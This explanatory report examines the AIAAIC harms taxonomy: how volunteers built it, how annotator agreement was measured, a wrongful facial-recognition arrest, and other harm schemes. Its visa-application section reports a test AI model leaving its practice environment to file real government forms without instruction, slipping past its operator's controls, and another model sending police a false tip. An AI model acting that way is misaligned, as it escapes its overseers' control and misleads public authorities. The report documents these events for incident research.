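# The AIAAIC taxonomy of AI, algorithmic and automation harms

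## What is the AIAAIC harms taxonomy, and how was it made?

The AIAAIC harms taxonomy classifies the damage that artificial intelligence (AI), algorithms and automated systems do to people, organisations, societies and the environment. It has nine harm types, such as Physical and Reputational, which are divided into 69 specific harms, such as bodily injury and defamation, each with a short definition. AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, an independent initiative that runs a public repository of cases where such systems caused damage or public anger. A working group of volunteers wrote the taxonomy, drawing mainly on that repository. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) presented it in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, posted in July 2024 and revised that November.

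### The repository

Charlie Pownall, AIAAIC's founder and managing editor, began the collection in June 2019. It started as a private professional project on the reputational risks of AI and only later became an open resource for researchers, teachers, journalists and policymakers, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in the catalogue of the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Anyone may propose a case through AIAAIC's web form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and AIAAIC reviews each proposal against its criteria. It particularly wants cases with demonstrable harm, but its early interest in reputation still shows in the criteria, because it also wants cases where a lack of transparency about a system contributed to a controversy or backlash. An entry can therefore record a controversy without proof that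 anyone was harmed.

Each entry lists details such as the year, country, sector, operator and purpose of the system, and links to a longer account. The repository also covers datasets and individual systems, such as GPT-4, according to a description by the data journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*. The count was above 1,000 when beSpacific published the description. By the time of the 2024 paper, it had passed 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports.

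For comparison, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a similar public collection, held 1,460 incidents in 2026 and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. Method probably explains much of the gap, since the OECD uses language models to sort events, while people select and write up AIAAIC's cases by hand. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) still lists this as AIAAIC's current practice. Hand curation also makes the repository depend on the people who do it. In *AI incident monitoring*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a writer who later joined AIAAIC judged it "highly dependent on two individuals".

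### Incident, harm, risk and hazard

Abercrombie and colleagues define a harm as any form of damage, including physical and psychological, that third parties suffer because somebody used an AI, algorithmic or automated system. An incident is the event that leads to the harm. AIAAIC defines it as "a sudden known or unknown event (or 'trigger') that becomes public" in the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis (quoted in Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*). One incident can involve many harms.

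A risk is the possibility of a future harm, usually judged by its likelihood and severity. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (OECD, 2024) makes the same distinction and ties incidents to actual harm and hazards to potential harm. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian and breaks their leg. The collision is the incident and the broken leg is the harm. A braking fault that engineers find before anyone gets hurt is a hazard, and an estimate of how often such faults will injure people, and how badly, describes a risk.

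*Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025), co-written by AIAAIC's founder, complains that researchers and companies confuse risks with harms. It gives the example of a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, though a missing safeguard can at most lead to one. Pownall and Kanayama also suspect a motive, since talking about speculative risks can let a company avoid answering for damage already done. They also object that the International AI Safety Report, prepared for the Paris AI Action Summit, described AIAAIC's own taxonomy as a taxonomy of hazards.

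That was a mistake, because the categories are kinds of damage, not sources of danger. Pownall and Kanayama reserve "harm" for damage that has already occurred. But the mistake is understandable, because annotators using the taxonomy can mark a harm as potential, and the working group originally set out to classify "near-term risks and harms" together.

### Why the working group wanted another taxonomy

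The AIAAIC taxonomy is meant to address a gap in public knowledge about the harm caused by AI, algorithmic and automated systems. Without laws or reporting standards that compel them, the companies that build and run these systems have little reason to admit to damage, since an admission invites lawsuits and bad publicity. As a result, consumers and citizens know that AI is around them but not what it has done to people in their position, and they often fail to report harm. The taxonomy's shared names for harms are intended to make it easier for citizens to file complaints, journalists to find patterns across cases, and campaign groups to keep records.

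Abercrombie and colleagues thought the existing taxonomies could not do this job because they were narrow, inconsistent in their terms and quick to go out of date, and because most served practitioners and governments. Their overview of fourteen earlier risk and harm taxonomies supports the point about audience, at least by their own labelling, since it lists the public as the target audience of only one. They have less evidence that the others are unclear, because nobody tested which of two competing taxonomies lay readers understood better.

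Another reason for the taxonomy was that the limitations of the repository's existing classification scheme were making the collection hard to manage, just as generative AI and emotion recognition were bringing in new kinds of cases.

The authors call their alternative "human-centred", and they mean several things by it. The categories should follow from what happened to people and other affected parties in actual incidents. Ordinary users as well as experts should be able to understand them. The work was also done by volunteers, in contrast to the badly treated gig workers whom some technology companies have used to label harmful content. This last point is about fair labour rather than the quality of the categories.

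The approach is called "outside-in" because AIAAIC first collected a large number of events that outsiders had reported, and the working group then based its categories on them. An inside-out approach would start with a scheme of safety failures or vulnerabilities and apply it to every event from the first report onwards. The first draft also drew on earlier taxonomies and human rights law, so the procedure was not purely outside-in.

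### From the open call to a first draft

In June 2023 the project put out an open call for participants, and more than 25 volunteers responded, all in a personal capacity. They included journalists, lawyers, sociologists, computer scientists and user experience specialists. The authors stress that neither companies nor governments paid for the work. They also wanted a taxonomy that would suit different social, geographical and cultural settings, but twelve of the paper's sixteen authors gave European affiliations.

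The group met at least once a fortnight and made decisions by "rough consensus", a rule it borrowed from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. Under this rule, a group does not count votes, and it may overrule an objection only after properly considering and answering it. The volunteers used this method to settle on their aims, which included making the taxonomy clear to non-specialists, broad enough for many technologies, easy to extend and readable by machines.

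The group surveyed about 50 users of the repository by email, asking how they used it, what they found lacking and what they wanted from it. The respondents worked at places such as Mozilla, University College London, Australia's national science agency and the University of Science and Technology of China. Some were members of the working group, and the rest had taken part in an AIAAIC user survey in 2023. Because they knew the repository well, their answers could reveal little about the wider public that the authors hoped to reach. The paper does not give those answers.

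The volunteers then reviewed existing taxonomies and the wider literature on the risks of AI. For their initial definitions, they also consulted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights, the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles. This influence is visible in the finished text, where the specific harm "loss of right to free elections" concerns elections "at reasonable intervals by secret ballot", a phrase from a protocol to the European Convention.

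Next, the group showed its draft to experts at campaign organisations, universities, news publishers and elsewhere, and asked whether it was thorough and practical. The experts commented on economics, human rights, misinformation, law, politics and sustainability. The authors thank them by name but do not record which comments led to which changes.

### Nine rounds of annotation

The most systematic part of the work took place between February and April 2024, when the volunteers tested the draft on real incidents from the repository. They chose some at random and others because they were clearly different from one another. Annotators read about each incident and recorded its harms. The group then compared the results, looked for disagreements, and revised the definitions each week.

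The volunteers built an open-source tool for this. It lists the categories in drop-down menus, provides their definitions, and collects comments. For each incident, it draws a Sankey diagram, whose bands show how the annotators' answers split, and calculates a score for their agreement.

Nine rounds produced more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, or roughly 26 per incident. Each annotation is one person's record of one harm in one incident, so five people who each found five harms in an incident would produce 25.

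### Krippendorff's alpha

The agreement score is Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure in fields where several people code the same material. Raw agreement can flatter annotators, because two people who ticked boxes at random would still coincide some of the time. Alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

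Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

If two annotators judge ten incidents for a single harm, such as privacy loss, and both answer yes on four, both answer no on four, and split on two, their observed disagreement is 2/10, or 0.20. Expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all twenty would differ. Ten of the answers are yes and ten are no, so after the first draw, ten of the remaining nineteen are its opposite, and the chance is 10/19, or 0.526. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20/0.526, or 0.62. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on data that reach 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions down to about 0.67, so these annotators would fall short even though they agreed on 80% of the incidents.

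The result also depends on how common the harm is. In every example in the table below, the annotators disagree on two incidents out of ten, and only the proportion of yes and no answers changes.

| Both yes | Both no | Split | Raw agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.526 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 0.337 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.189 | −0.06 |

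When a harm is rare, two people mostly agree that it is absent, and this agreement does little to raise alpha. This matters here because most of the 69 specific harms will be absent from any one incident.

Abercrombie and colleagues use average alpha as their performance indicator. They expect it to approach 1 as the taxonomy improves but never reach it, because annotators vary and new uses of technology keep appearing. They report no value for any round, any incident or the whole exercise, so readers cannot tell whether agreement was high or whether it rose.

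They also don't explain how they calculated alpha, and the choice of method makes a large difference. Annotators could list as many harms as they found, so the tool had to compare sets. Suppose one person records privacy loss, discrimination and dignity loss, and another records only the first two. If the sets must match exactly, this is total disagreement. If the measure gives credit for overlap, they share two harms out of three, so the disagreement is one third. If each of the 69 specific harms counts as a separate yes-or-no question, they differ on one in 69. The disagreement expected by chance also changes with the method. Even a published alpha would be hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

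### How much the testing can support

The authors acknowledge that the taxonomy's main weakness is that nobody outside the working group had tested it before publication. Their abstract mentions "crowdsourced annotation testing", which should be read as testing by the group's own volunteers. People who have spent weeks arguing over a definition know what it was meant to exclude, while a newcomer has only the wording. Even a rise in alpha, the measure of agreement between annotators, could reflect either clearer definitions or annotators getting used to one another's habits. To tell which, the group would have had to keep the wording fixed and ask outsiders to annotate new incidents.

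The test sample of 39 incidents was also small. It covered less than 3% of the repository, and the taxonomy has more specific harms than the test had incidents. Because one incident can involve many harms, every category may still have been used, but some may well have come up only once or twice. The paper doesn't report how often each one appeared.

The repository also depends on what other people choose to publish. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a security study that drew 342 incidents from AIAAIC, says this material "reads like journalism", with news summaries of algorithmic discrimination and deepfake misuse. Li and colleagues, who worked with incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, say that sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonations, may get too much coverage, while problems in the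 design and development of a system may get too little because companies need not disclose what they find in their own tests. They add that people who use AI at work or university without permission have good reason to hide it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats incident databases as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm because so much goes unreported.

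This bias matters less for a taxonomy than for a set of statistics, because one well-documented case is enough to justify a category, however rare or common such cases are. But some harms never become cases at all. Li and colleagues point out that AIAAIC defines an incident as something sudden, so harms that build up over months or years, such as a decline in critical thinking or damage to the climate, will seldom appear in the repository. The taxonomy includes both. It lists eight specific environmental harms, from carbon emissions to excessive landfill, but when Li and colleagues coded 499 generative AI incidents, they found so few environmental harms that they left them out of one of their charts. That part of the taxonomy was probably based more on the literature than on incidents, which is a sensible way to cover harms missing from the repository but means that the outside-in method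 did not supply everything.

### Later versions

Abercrombie and colleagues called the published taxonomy a "first version" and expected to add to it, mostly with more specific harms. They also hoped to open the annotation to a wider public and perhaps to extend the taxonomy to causes and risks. It had reached at least version 1.7 by September 2025, when *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cited that version.

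Their study reuses 816 annotations from 14 March to 11 April 2024. The data contain both "Emotional & psychological" and "Psychological" as harm categories, though the published taxonomy has only the shorter name, and they contain no environmental category. The most likely explanation for the double label is that the group renamed the category during testing. The environmental type may have been added late, or perhaps nobody used it in those weeks. If the categories did change between rounds, an alpha averaged across all nine would mix scores for different versions of the taxonomy.

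No one seems to have published a later test of the taxonomy with outsiders. Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who had no part in writing it, came closest when they used it as one of the starting points for their own list of harms. But they merged it with another taxonomy, revised the result as they went, and settled every disagreement between their two coders by discussion, so their work doesn't measure how consistently outsiders would apply the original categories.

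## How does it sort harms, and where does the sorting become difficult?

The nine harm types differ greatly in size. Societal and Cultural has fifteen specific harms, while Reputational, the subject AIAAIC started from, has two. The counts reflect how finely the working group divided each type, not how common or serious its harms are. The table shortens the definitions from Abercrombie and colleagues.

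| Harm type | What it covers | Specific harms | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of the ability or right to make decisions, or to control one's identity or work | 4 | Impersonation/identity theft; IP/copyright loss |
| Physical | Injury to people or damage to physical property | 4 | Bodily injury; property damage |
| Psychological | Direct or indirect damage to mental health | 11 | Addiction; trauma |
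| Reputational | Damage to the good name of a person, group or organisation | 2 | Defamation/libel/slander; loss of confidence/trust |
| Financial and Business | Damage to people's finances, or strategic, operational, legal or financial damage to an organisation | 7 | Livelihood loss; monopolisation |
| Human Rights and Civil Liberties | Use or misuse of technology that compromises basic rights and freedoms | 11 | Discrimination; privacy loss |
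| Societal and Cultural | Damage to the working of societies, communities and economies | 15 | Job losses; stereotyping |
| Political and Economic | Manipulation of political beliefs, and damage to political institutions and government services | 7 | Electoral interference; critical infrastructure damage |
| Environmental | Direct or indirect damage to the environment | 8 | Carbon emissions; electronic waste |

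### The rules

Annotators classify the damage, not its cause. If an automated system wrongly stops a family's welfare payments, the specific harm is "benefits/entitlements loss", whether the fault lay in the data, the program or an official who misread the output. Abercrombie and colleagues chose this approach so that a wide range of people could understand the categories and apply them to any technology.

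An annotator can record any number of harms for an incident, including several of the same type. If the family in the example also suffered anxiety and fell into debt, each of these harms would get its own entry.

The taxonomy can list similar harms under two types if they represent different ideas. "Personal health deterioration" is a Physical harm and concerns one individual, while "damage to public health" is a Societal and Cultural harm and concerns groups. When a system makes many people ill, both harms probably apply.

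Finally, the annotator marks each harm as actual if the public sources explicitly state that it happened, or potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely to occur. AIAAIC labels each harm separately, so one incident can have both actual and potential harms, whereas the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards applies to whole events.

### A wrongful arrest

On 14 July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She says she had never been to the state. The real suspect had used a fake ID, and police in neighbouring West Fargo ran its photo through Clearview AI, a facial recognition service with billions of pictures, according to the television channel A&E (2026). The software returned Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead, and a Fargo detective asked for a warrant.

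Lipps spent just over five months in jail. Tennessee held her first, while authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond she could not pay. Her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges in December. IBTimes UK's *AI News* reports that the charges were dropped "without prejudice", which means prosecutors could bring them again.

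Lipps sued the city and the detective in September 2026. *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (ABC News, 2026) reports that her complaint includes the loss of her home, car and other property. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) quotes the complaint's account of her panic attacks and distrust of strangers. The classification below is this report's, not AIAAIC's.

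| Specific harm | Harm type | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of right to liberty and security | Human Rights and Civil Liberties | Actual | She spent over five months in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges |
| Loss of right to due process | Human Rights and Civil Liberties | Actual | The police chief admitted errors in the investigation |
| Dignity loss | Human Rights and Civil Liberties | Actual | She says jail staff withheld her dentures, and that she still lives under suspicion |
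| Trauma | Psychological | Actual | She alleges continuing trauma |
| Anxiety/depression | Psychological | Actual | She alleges anxiety and panic attacks that persist despite treatment |
| Alienation/isolation | Psychological | Actual | She says she no longer socialises |
| Bodily injury | Physical | Actual | She alleges physical injuries from her time in jail |
| Personal health deterioration | Physical | Potential | She says jail staff withheld her medication |
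| Financial/earnings loss | Financial and Business | Actual | She says she lost her car and other property |
| Livelihood loss | Financial and Business | Potential | Losing her home may make it hard to support herself |
| Defamation/libel/slander | Reputational | Actual | A false match led police to treat her as a criminal |
| Loss of confidence/trust | Reputational | Potential | Her lawyer says nobody has formally cleared her, which may affect her relationships |
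| Institutional trust loss | Political and Economic | Potential | The police chief apologised for any effect on public trust |

This makes thirteen specific harms under six types, nine of them actual and four potential. Another annotator could easily produce a different list, and might add privacy loss because Clearview AI gathered many of its pictures from the internet. The missing car does not clearly fit property damage, because the definition covers damage and destruction, and Lipps says only that she lost the car.

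Leaving out "over-reliance" is harder to justify. Its definition covers excessive belief in a system's accuracy that leads to complacency, which is close to what Lipps accuses the police of. The rule about causes excludes it because the police's complacency was a cause of her harm, not a harm she suffered. But that rule is awkward to apply when the list of harms itself includes a cause.

The labels "actual" and "potential" do not fit disputed harms well. Six of the nine harms labelled actual rest on Lipps's account. The former police chief conceded "investigative errors" and said that officers should not have used the facial recognition tool, but the city's lawyers now deny all of Lipps's allegations and want the court to dismiss the case, according to the radio station Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). Abercrombie and colleagues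 do not explain whether a plaintiff's complaint counts as a source that explicitly states a harm. An annotator who wanted corroboration could hardly use "potential" instead, since that label describes something likely to happen, not a disputed past loss. The scheme needs a third label, such as "alleged", for court cases.

The taxonomy also lacks a rule for harms with more than one cause. A harm has to result from the use of a system, but part of Lipps's time in the Tennessee jail was related to her probation, and people, not the software, requested the warrant and set the bond. An annotator can record that she lost her liberty, but not how much of that loss was due to the false match.

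### Twenty visa applications

Lipps's case is difficult because so much damage followed from one mistake. Another case from 2026 raises the opposite difficulty. In October the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed visa applications with the US State Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's live website and submitted it there.

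It sent one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a department official said the model had not hacked or compromised any department systems.

Few of the 69 specific harms come close to fitting this case. "Public service delivery deterioration" applies when people could not use a public system as they reasonably expected, and 20 unprocessed forms are unlikely to have had that effect. "Impersonation/identity theft" would apply if the model had used a real person's details to defraud or harm them, but the published accounts mention no such person. Anthropic's reputation may have suffered, but "loss of confidence/trust" covers misleading or unfair changes in how others see an organisation, and criticism of something that really happened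 is neither misleading nor unfair.

The best candidate is "breach of ethics/values/norms", which covers any "actual or perceived violation" of established standards. The White House's AI task force called the activity "unauthorized and fraudulent", so an annotator could mark this harm as actual. However, the definition describes bad conduct rather than damage, and it would fit almost every controversy in the repository. If a harm must involve damage to a third party, as in the taxonomy's general definition, it is better to answer that no specific harm applies.

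The "potential" label doesn't solve this. Anthropic told the government that the activity had stopped, so the sources don't suggest that damage from these applications is still likely. Damage that could have happened in August but didn't is a near miss. A framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, does include harm that "nearly happened", according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

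A record of damage therefore omits the most worrying parts of the event. The model left its practice environment without instructions to do so, Anthropic's controls did not stop it, and the company did not discover the applications until late September. In October, US federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a category for such events, called "control incidents." Hoefer explains that these are events in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. The guidance has a separate category for near misses. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident.

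Another event that Anthropic disclosed at the same time shows how much the record depends on luck. One of its models sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". An annotator could reasonably mark "information degradation" as a potential harm, because the message might have misled detectives. In both events a model sent a form it should not have sent, but only the tip would clearly get a harm entry.

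This omission is reasonable because the taxonomy is meant to help the public name damage. The repository also accepts controversies without proven harm, so AIAAIC could still list the visa applications. But a researcher who counted harms to judge how well companies control their models would miss those applications.

### Unclear boundaries

Some overlaps are harder to defend than the one between personal and public health. "Livelihood loss", a Financial and Business harm, means that an individual or group can no longer support itself. "Job loss/losses", a Societal and Cultural harm, means that technology replaces human jobs. The difference is closer to one between effect and cause, which the rules were meant to exclude. The number of people affected does not fully explain it, since livelihood loss includes groups. The definition of livelihood loss also lists natural disasters as a cause,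 which is strange in a taxonomy of harm from AI.

Suppose an illustrator loses most of her clients to an image generator. She has lost income, her livelihood may be at risk, and a machine has displaced her work. One annotator might record only one of these harms and another might record all three, even if they agree about what happened to her. Such differences would lower the agreement scores that the working group used to test its definitions.

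The two election harms are easier to separate, though they can overlap. "Loss of right to free elections" means people cannot freely take part, for example because faulty software removes them from the electoral roll. "Electoral interference" means somebody generates false information that can mislead voters or undermine their trust. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a robocall that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. This is clearly electoral interference, but if it stopped anyone from voting, an annotator could argue that it also belongs under "loss of right to free elections".

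The difficulty is in labelling the harm as actual or potential. The definition of electoral interference requires only information that "can" mislead, so the harm is actual as soon as the call goes out, even if every voter ignores it and the damage to the election is still only potential. The definition of "pollution" has a similar fault, because it covers "actual or potential pollution" and so includes both labels in one harm.

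The general definition of harm is unclear too, because Abercrombie and colleagues limit it to "third-parties" without saying who the first and second parties are. Lipps is a third party in any ordinary sense, since she neither made nor used the software. But a teenager who becomes addicted to an app is its user, and addiction is one of the specific harms. The definition of coercion also mentions "user beliefs". The most sensible reading is that third parties are everyone except the organisations that build or run the system. Even this reading fails when a company's own AI agent deletes its customer records, because "business operations/infrastructure damage" describes the result well, but the victim is the company that ran the system.

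Annotators who choose a harm type before looking for a specific harm can also make mistakes, because some type definitions don't match the harms listed under them. Political and Economic includes "economic instability" and "power concentration", but its definition never mentions the economy, while the definition of Societal and Cultural does. The definition of Political and Economic mentions government services, but "public service delivery deterioration" is listed under Societal and Cultural. Readers can therefore misinterpret counts of harms by type unless they check which specific harms are included.

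Other entries are too broad or too narrow for their names:

- **Loss of life** includes "suicide, extinction or cessation". One person's death and the end of humanity would therefore get the same entry, and the authors do not explain what "cessation" adds. A scheme that recorded severity could at least tell them apart.
- **Sexualisation** means "sexual interest in a technology or application". This describes an attraction and not any damage from it. An adult who happily flirts with a chatbot would qualify, while a woman whose colleagues make fake nude pictures of her would not. An annotator would have to record her case under objectification, harassment or another harm.
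- **Self-harm** covers people who seek out or share hurtful content about themselves, leading to low self-esteem and self-harm. The definition uses the term that it is supposed to explain. It also leaves out someone who cuts themselves because a chatbot encouraged it, unless hurtful content about them was involved. Bodily injury would fit better.
- **Increased competition** means using technology unethically to gain market share. The name suggests that competition itself is harmful, which most economists would dispute.

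These are mostly drafting faults that a few wording changes would fix. But they matter more here than they would in a manual for trained coders, because the taxonomy is for people who have only the wording to go by.

### The authors' reply and their warnings

Abercrombie and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They did not intend the specific harms to be mutually exclusive, and they expect to change definitions and groupings as new cases appear. They argue that a classification of harm from new technology has to be flexible, unlike a classification of plants or animals, which benefits from stability.

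One event can reasonably have several entries. Lipps lost her liberty, her property and her peace of mind, and recording only one of these would describe her case badly. Flexibility helps less where annotators have to guess which of two definitions applies, as with livelihood loss and job losses. Changing definitions also makes trends harder to interpret, because a rise in some harm from one year to the next could reflect a new definition. Researchers can only rule this out if they know which version each annotator used, or reclassify the older cases.

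The authors also warn that people may put effort into classifying harms without reducing any of them. They add that if the categories are too few or too crude, people may misunderstand what kind of harm occurred and how severe it was, and then respond inadequately. In the Lipps table, "loss of right to liberty and security: actual" would read the same if the police had released her after one night.

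The third warning is about normalisation. Placing an event in a category invites comparison with other events, which can make it seem less important than it was to the people involved. This is a particular concern for harms that are severe for a small group but that most people never experience. In a chart of several thousand harms, Lipps's five months in jail would be a barely visible part of one bar.

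Grouping cases can also make a harm harder to dismiss. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2021 over a wrongful arrest in Detroit that relied on facial recognition, supporters of the technology called it an isolated mistake. That defence is much harder to maintain against a list of cases. The ACLU's Georgia branch lists Lipps among more than a dozen people whom police wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition, and its list keeps the name, place and date for each case.

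## How does it differ from other classifications of AI harm and risk?

### A comparison on AIAAIC's own terms

Abercrombie and colleagues compare their taxonomy with eight others in a table of the harm types each one covers. Only the AIAAIC column is full, but this was almost inevitable because the rows are AIAAIC's own nine harm types. The table therefore does not show that the nine types cover every kind of harm, and is more useful for seeing which of them the other taxonomies lack.

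The closest rival comes from Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, with eight ticks out of nine.

| Scheme | Ticks | AIAAIC types without a tick |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | 8 | Reputational |
| EPIC, a US privacy group, on generative AI | 7 | Societal and Cultural; Environmental |
| Sony researchers, on speech generators | 7 | Human Rights and Civil Liberties; Environmental |
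| OECD | 6 | Autonomy; Financial and Business; Environmental |
| CSET | 6 | Autonomy; Psychological; Reputational |
| Microsoft Azure | 5 | Autonomy; Reputational; Financial and Business; Societal and Cultural |
| Critch and Russell, on society-wide risks | 4 | Autonomy; Physical; Reputational; Human Rights and Civil Liberties; Environmental |
| Alan Turing Institute | 3 | Autonomy; Physical; Reputational; Financial and Business; Political and Economic; Environmental |

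The eight other classifications most often leave out Autonomy, Reputational and Environmental harms, each of which appears in only three of them. Psychological harms appear in seven, as do Political and Economic harms.

Some of the blanks look wrong. The February 2023 version of Shelby and colleagues' paper lists "reputational harms", so it would cover all nine types. CSET's framework mentions both psychological harm and damage to a company's reputation, although neither is in its main list of suggested categories. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident includes harm to the environment, but Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2023 OECD paper.

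The ticks are also a poor measure of breadth. Sony's taxonomy covers only speech generators but has more ticks than the OECD's. Abercrombie and colleagues seem to recognise this, because they name the OECD, CSET and Shelby schemes, not EPIC's or Sony's, as the most similar to theirs in scope and purpose.

AIAAIC's taxonomy would also have gaps if the comparison used another classification's headings. For example, Shelby and colleagues include the extra work people do when a system performs badly for them, such as changing how they speak so that it understands them. None of AIAAIC's 69 specific harms clearly covers this.

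### What the schemes record

The larger differences are in what each group set out to classify. AIAAIC's volunteers worked mainly from incidents. Shelby and colleagues, most of them at Google, worked from research. They searched the computing literature in 2022, kept 172 articles and frameworks, and grouped the harms they found into five themes. Three of these concern unequal treatment of social groups:

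- **Representational harms** are portrayals that stereotype, demean or erase a group.
- **Allocative harms** are unfair distributions of things such as jobs, housing and credit.
- **Quality-of-service harms** arise when a system works worse for some people because of who they are.

The other two themes are interpersonal harms, such as harassment and loss of privacy, and societal harms, such as disinformation and environmental damage. Shelby and colleagues wrote for product builders who know little about harm and want to anticipate it before launch. They acknowledge that their academic sources leave out campaigns by affected communities, so their taxonomy could be missing harms that researchers had not written about. AIAAIC has a similar problem with harms that journalists have not reported.

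Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected other people's classifications. The March 2026 version of their database, which is run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sort the risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, and also by cause, which has three parts:

- **Entity:** a human or an AI system brings the risk about.
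- **Intent:** the outcome is intentional or unintentional.
- **Timing:** the risk arises before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "other" option. For entity, 21% of the coded risks fall there, because the original documents were unclear about who or what was responsible or described an interaction between people and machines. This gives some support to AIAAIC's decision to leave causes out. If specialists' own descriptions so often leave responsibility unclear, a member of the public with only a news story will struggle to identify it. But anyone who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause, which AIAAIC's harm categories don't include.

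CSET's scheme is closer to AIAAIC's, because it also began with incidents. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed it after CSET had spent a year annotating about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database. They divide harm into tangible harm, such as a broken arm, which an outsider can observe and verify, and intangible harm, such as a loss of trust, which usually has to be inferred.

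They made this division because annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one of their cases, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say it caused the fans or the referee real distress. AIAAIC has no such division, although a researcher could rebuild much of it by sorting its 69 specific harms into two groups.

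Hoffmann and Frase also separate a "harm event", in which harm definitely occurred, from a "harm issue", in which it reasonably could have. This resembles AIAAIC's distinction between actual and potential harm. But when CSET adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database, it dropped the distinction for intangible harms, because the line was less clear and the reports often had too little detail. AIAAIC expects its annotators to make that judgement for every harm, including intangible ones such as dignity loss and institutional trust loss. CSET's experience is a reason to treat AIAAIC's actual and potential labels for intangible harms with caution.

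The two also differ in which technologies they cover. CSET's version for the database leaves out rule-based and statistical systems. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that included a multiplier for race and so underestimated the risk to Black patients. They do not count this as AI harm because the formula is not AI. The harm would qualify for AIAAIC, which also covers algorithms and automation.

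Neither scheme measures severity, though Hoffmann and Frase planned to add it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* does, rating each incident in the AI Incident Database from Negligible to Catastrophic in each of 13 harm categories. Ten derive from CSET's taxonomy, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. AIAAIC's taxonomy has no separate entry for the last of these, so an annotator would have to use harassment, objectification or another general harm.

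A language model assigns the ratings. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but gives no figure, and two experts may not agree very well. MIT also warns that the tracker misses diffuse harms, such as worker displacement, because it rates one incident at a time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that MIT sorts the same incidents with the risk repository's cause and domain categories.

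| Scheme | Unit classified | Evidence base | Cause | Severity | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAAIC (Abercrombie and colleagues) | Each harm in an incident | AIAAIC's incidents, earlier taxonomies and human rights law | No | No | The public, campaigners, journalists, policymakers |
| CSET (Hoffmann and Frase) | A harm with a direct link to an AI system | About 100 annotated incidents | The link to AI; some versions add the system's autonomy | Planned; annotators can note numbers injured or money lost | Researchers and organisations that track harm |
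| Shelby and colleagues | A type of harm | 172 articles and frameworks | Only in the descriptions of some themes | No | People who build AI products, and researchers |
| MIT repository (Slattery and colleagues) | A risk from an existing framework | 1,725 risks in 74 documents | Entity, intent and timing | No | Researchers, auditors, policymakers, companies, the public |
| MIT tracker (MIT) | An incident | Reports in the AI Incident Database | Uses the repository's categories | Five levels in each of 13 categories | People looking for trends across incidents |

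### The wrongful arrest under the other schemes

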